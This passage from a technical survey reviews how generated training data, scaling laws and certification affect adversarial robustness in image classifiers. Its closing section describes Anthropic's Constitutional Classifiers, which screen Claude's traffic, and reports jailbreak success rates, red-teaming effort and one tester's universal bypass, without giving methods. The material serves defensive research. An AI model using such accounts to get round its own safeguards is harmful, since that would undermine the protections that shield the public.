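Prach and Lampert also checked whether CIFAR-10 contains anything like the tiny feature in their constructed task. They computed the dataset's principal components and removed the 512 with the greatest variance. Only 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network reached a certified accuracy of only 9%. They then restored the top 16 components, which brought the variance back to 74%. The ordinary network's accuracy was 86%, but certified accuracy rose only to 35%. Evidently, CIFAR-10 contains faint patterns that predict the class well but that a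 robust classifier cannot use, so it has to rely on stronger patterns that take more examples to learn.

### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10. They used an ordinary network to guess a label for each photograph, then used the photographs and their guessed labels in adversarial training. This works because ordinary classification needs less data than robust classification, so a network that isn't robust enough to deploy can still label unperturbed photographs fairly accurately.

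Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used artificial images instead, including 100 million from a diffusion model. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn random noise into pictures like those in its training set. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 66.1%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* then raised this accuracy with a newer generator. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, collected results for several amounts of data, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained on the most images. All figures in the next table are for AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The two numbers after each network's name are its depth and width.

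| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.3% |
| 500,000 unlabelled photographs (2019) | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.5% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.1% |
| 1 million generated (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4% |
| 20 million generated (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.3% |
| 50 million generated (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% |
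| 300 million generated (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% |

The networks grew along with the datasets, and the network with 20 million images trained for six times as many epochs as the one with 1 million, so more data is not the only cause of the improvement. The quality of the images matters too. A small network trained on 20 million images from the 2023 generator had higher robust accuracy than a much larger network trained on 100 million older images.

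Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, ran a cleaner test. They trained the same vision transformer for the same number of epochs and changed only the proportion of generated images, which came from a pool of 50 million. They measured robustness with a 40-step gradient attack, so the robust accuracies are probably slightly too high:

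| Share of generated images | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% | 20.3 |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% | 26.3 |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% | 22.0 |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% | 20.6 |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% | 20.9 |

Generated images raised robust accuracy by 17 points without any change to the network. The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy first widened and then closed again, as in the Gaussian example, so a wider gap after adding data does not mean the data did harm. The original photographs hardly mattered by the end, since a network trained without them was only 0.2 points less robust than the best one.

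The diffusion model that generated these images was trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so the images do not count as new observations under Schmidt and colleagues' theorem. The theorem's lower bound applies to every learner, including one that trains a generator and then trains a classifier on its output. The gain suggests that ordinary adversarial training had left much of the information in the 50,000 photographs unused. Carmon and colleagues' unlabelled photographs, in contrast, did add new information.

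Researchers don't fully understand why generated images help so much. Most explanations credit the images' quality, but Huang and colleagues suspect that something else may matter more. They cite earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and they found that a network trained on generated images concentrates the information it uses in fewer directions. This would fit the finding that networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 become more robust when those subsets consist of easy images.

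A generator can also improve robustness without producing any images. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal features as well as the labels. This raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% with no generated images, and from 71.3% to 72.0% with 50 million.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the size of the network, the number of images and their quality. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted the test loss under attack with

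$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Both $B$ and $E$ rise as image quality falls, so poor images slow progress and also lower the best result that a designer can reach.

A larger computing budget is best used to increase the network and the dataset at about the same rate when the images are good, but mostly to increase the network with the worst images. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its 50 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of its size on a larger dataset, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. A larger budget raised it to 73.7%.

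In the fitted curves, accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. To find out why accuracy levels off there, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set is also about 90%.

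Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer showed anything recognisable or clearly showed an object of another class. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Only a few people judged the images, and all of them worked on the project, so these numbers are rough.

Even so, the invalid images show a weakness in the conflict graph. CIFAR-10 has no conflicts at 8/255, yet the attack turned some horse images into pictures that people would label differently. The dataset does not contain those pictures, so a limit computed from its pairwise distances does not account for them. A larger sample might contain some of these conflicts, which would raise the measured limit even though the task had not changed.

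### The current leaders

RobustBench ranks classifiers by AutoAttack and also accepts results from stronger attacks aimed at a particular defence. When Bunzel examined its four main rankings in July 2026, the newest entry dated from 2024, and the same method led all four. It comes from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, who modify networks that others have already trained:

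| Ranking | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The first of the leading networks, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained on CIFAR-10 mixed with their 300 million generated images. The next two, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, were also trained on generated images. But ImageNet already has more than a million photographs, and Bunzel counts only one of 30 robust ImageNet classifiers as using additional training data.

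Generated images can help on ImageNet too. Huang and colleagues added 4 million generated images to adversarial training at radius 4/255, and robust accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.3% for one architecture and from 51.6% to 54.9% for another. Both networks started from weights pretrained on a large image collection, which is another way of adding data.

The *MeanSparse* step passes once through the training set to find the mean and spread of each internal feature. When a feature falls close to its mean, the modified network replaces it with the mean, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. On CIFAR-10 this added 1.6 points to Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.7%. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the step hides gradients from an attacker, which has made other defences look stronger than they were. They report that attacks without gradients also do worse against the modified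 network, and that an attack designed for the method recovers only a little of the gain. The extra 1.6 points are still less certain than the roughly 18 points that came from more data, larger networks and longer training.

The largest vision transformer from Wu and colleagues reached 75.0% on CIFAR-10 without any such step. They trained it on the generated images from 2023 for 10,000 epochs, five times as long as their standard transformer.

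### Training networks that come with certificates

More data has also improved certified classifiers. Prach and Lampert trained their 1-Lipschitz networks with up to a million extra generated images. Certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains shrank unless they also enlarged the networks. They estimated that randomized smoothing, which certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, improved steadily with more data.

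The best 1-Lipschitz result they cite is 78.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, by Hu and colleagues, who also added a million generated images. Extending the trend of five points per doubling from 62% at 50,000 images would give about 83% at a million, so the result roughly fits the trend, although Hu and colleagues also improved the network and its training. They selected which generated images to keep using the outputs of a model trained on 940 million images, rather than distances between examples.

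Certified robustness remains far below measured robustness. The leading CIFAR-10 network in the ℓ2 ranking withstands AutoAttack on 87.3% of test images at a radius of 0.5, more than three times the radius at which Hu and colleagues certify 78.1%. Undiscovered attacks may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the constraints that make a network certifiable. In 2026, Huang and colleagues still described certified defences as often slow to run or less robust under attack than adversarially trained networks.

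Those constraints do not prevent high ordinary accuracy. By changing only the loss function, Prach and Lampert trained the same architecture either to 93.2% accuracy with no certificates or to 76.8% accuracy with 61.7% certified. No setting they tried achieved both high ordinary accuracy and a high certified percentage.

### Why the closest-pair bound misses this

Adding examples never increases the separation. With the kernel and ε fixed, the closest-pair bound would therefore rank the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at least as high as the same images plus 300 million more. But measured robust accuracy is almost 20 points higher with the larger set. The conflict graph has the same problem, since new examples can add conflicts but cannot remove any.

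More examples help the nearest-neighbour guarantee in one way: they shorten the distance from a new input to the nearest training example of its own class, but only very slowly. Prach and Lampert estimated from nearest-neighbour distances that CIFAR-10 behaves like data with about 28 dimensions. In 28 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest example takes about 270 million ($2^{28}$) times as many examples. Going from 50,000 images to 300 million shortens it by only about 27%, even if every generated image counts as a fresh observation. The separation also shrinks as examples are added, so the guarantee may not improve at all.

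Bounds from learning theory improve with the number of examples, but they require independent draws, which generated images are not. Even if the bounds applied, they would be the same for a good generator as for a bad one. Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted curves account for the difference because they include a measure of image quality, but they summarize past experiments on one dataset and don't prove anything about other datasets.

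The 300 million images probably help by ruling out fragile classifiers that fit the original 50,000. A bound that depends only on the closest pair cannot reflect this benefit, because it describes the hardest part of the training set and the new images mostly fall elsewhere.

### Training data generated from written rules

Designers of text classifiers often have no useful measure of distance between inputs. For example, Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to screen requests to some of its Claude language models, and the models' answers, for dangerous content such as help with chemical weapons. An attacker can reword a request freely, so there is no perturbation radius, and Anthropic measures robustness by how often attacks succeed.

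*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on generated data. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and a language model writes many example requests and answers for each kind. Automatic steps then translate and rephrase the examples, including into styles that attackers are known to use. When a new threat appears, the designers can change the constitution and generate new data.

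The rules deliberately cover harmless topics that resemble dangerous ones. For example, they allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Such pairs show the classifier the boundary between the classes, and without them it would refuse too many harmless requests, although leaving them out would make the classes better separated.

In a test with 10,000 generated attack prompts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. Outside testers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a single method that worked on most of the forbidden questions, but that prototype refused far too many harmless requests. In a public trial of the improved version, one participant found such a method. The measured protection is therefore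 an average over known kinds of attack and doesn't guarantee protection against new ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced both the computation required and the refusals of ordinary traffic. Its classifier evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. A first check, which uses the language model's internal activity and needs little computation, examines all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive classifier. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run that kind of classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.
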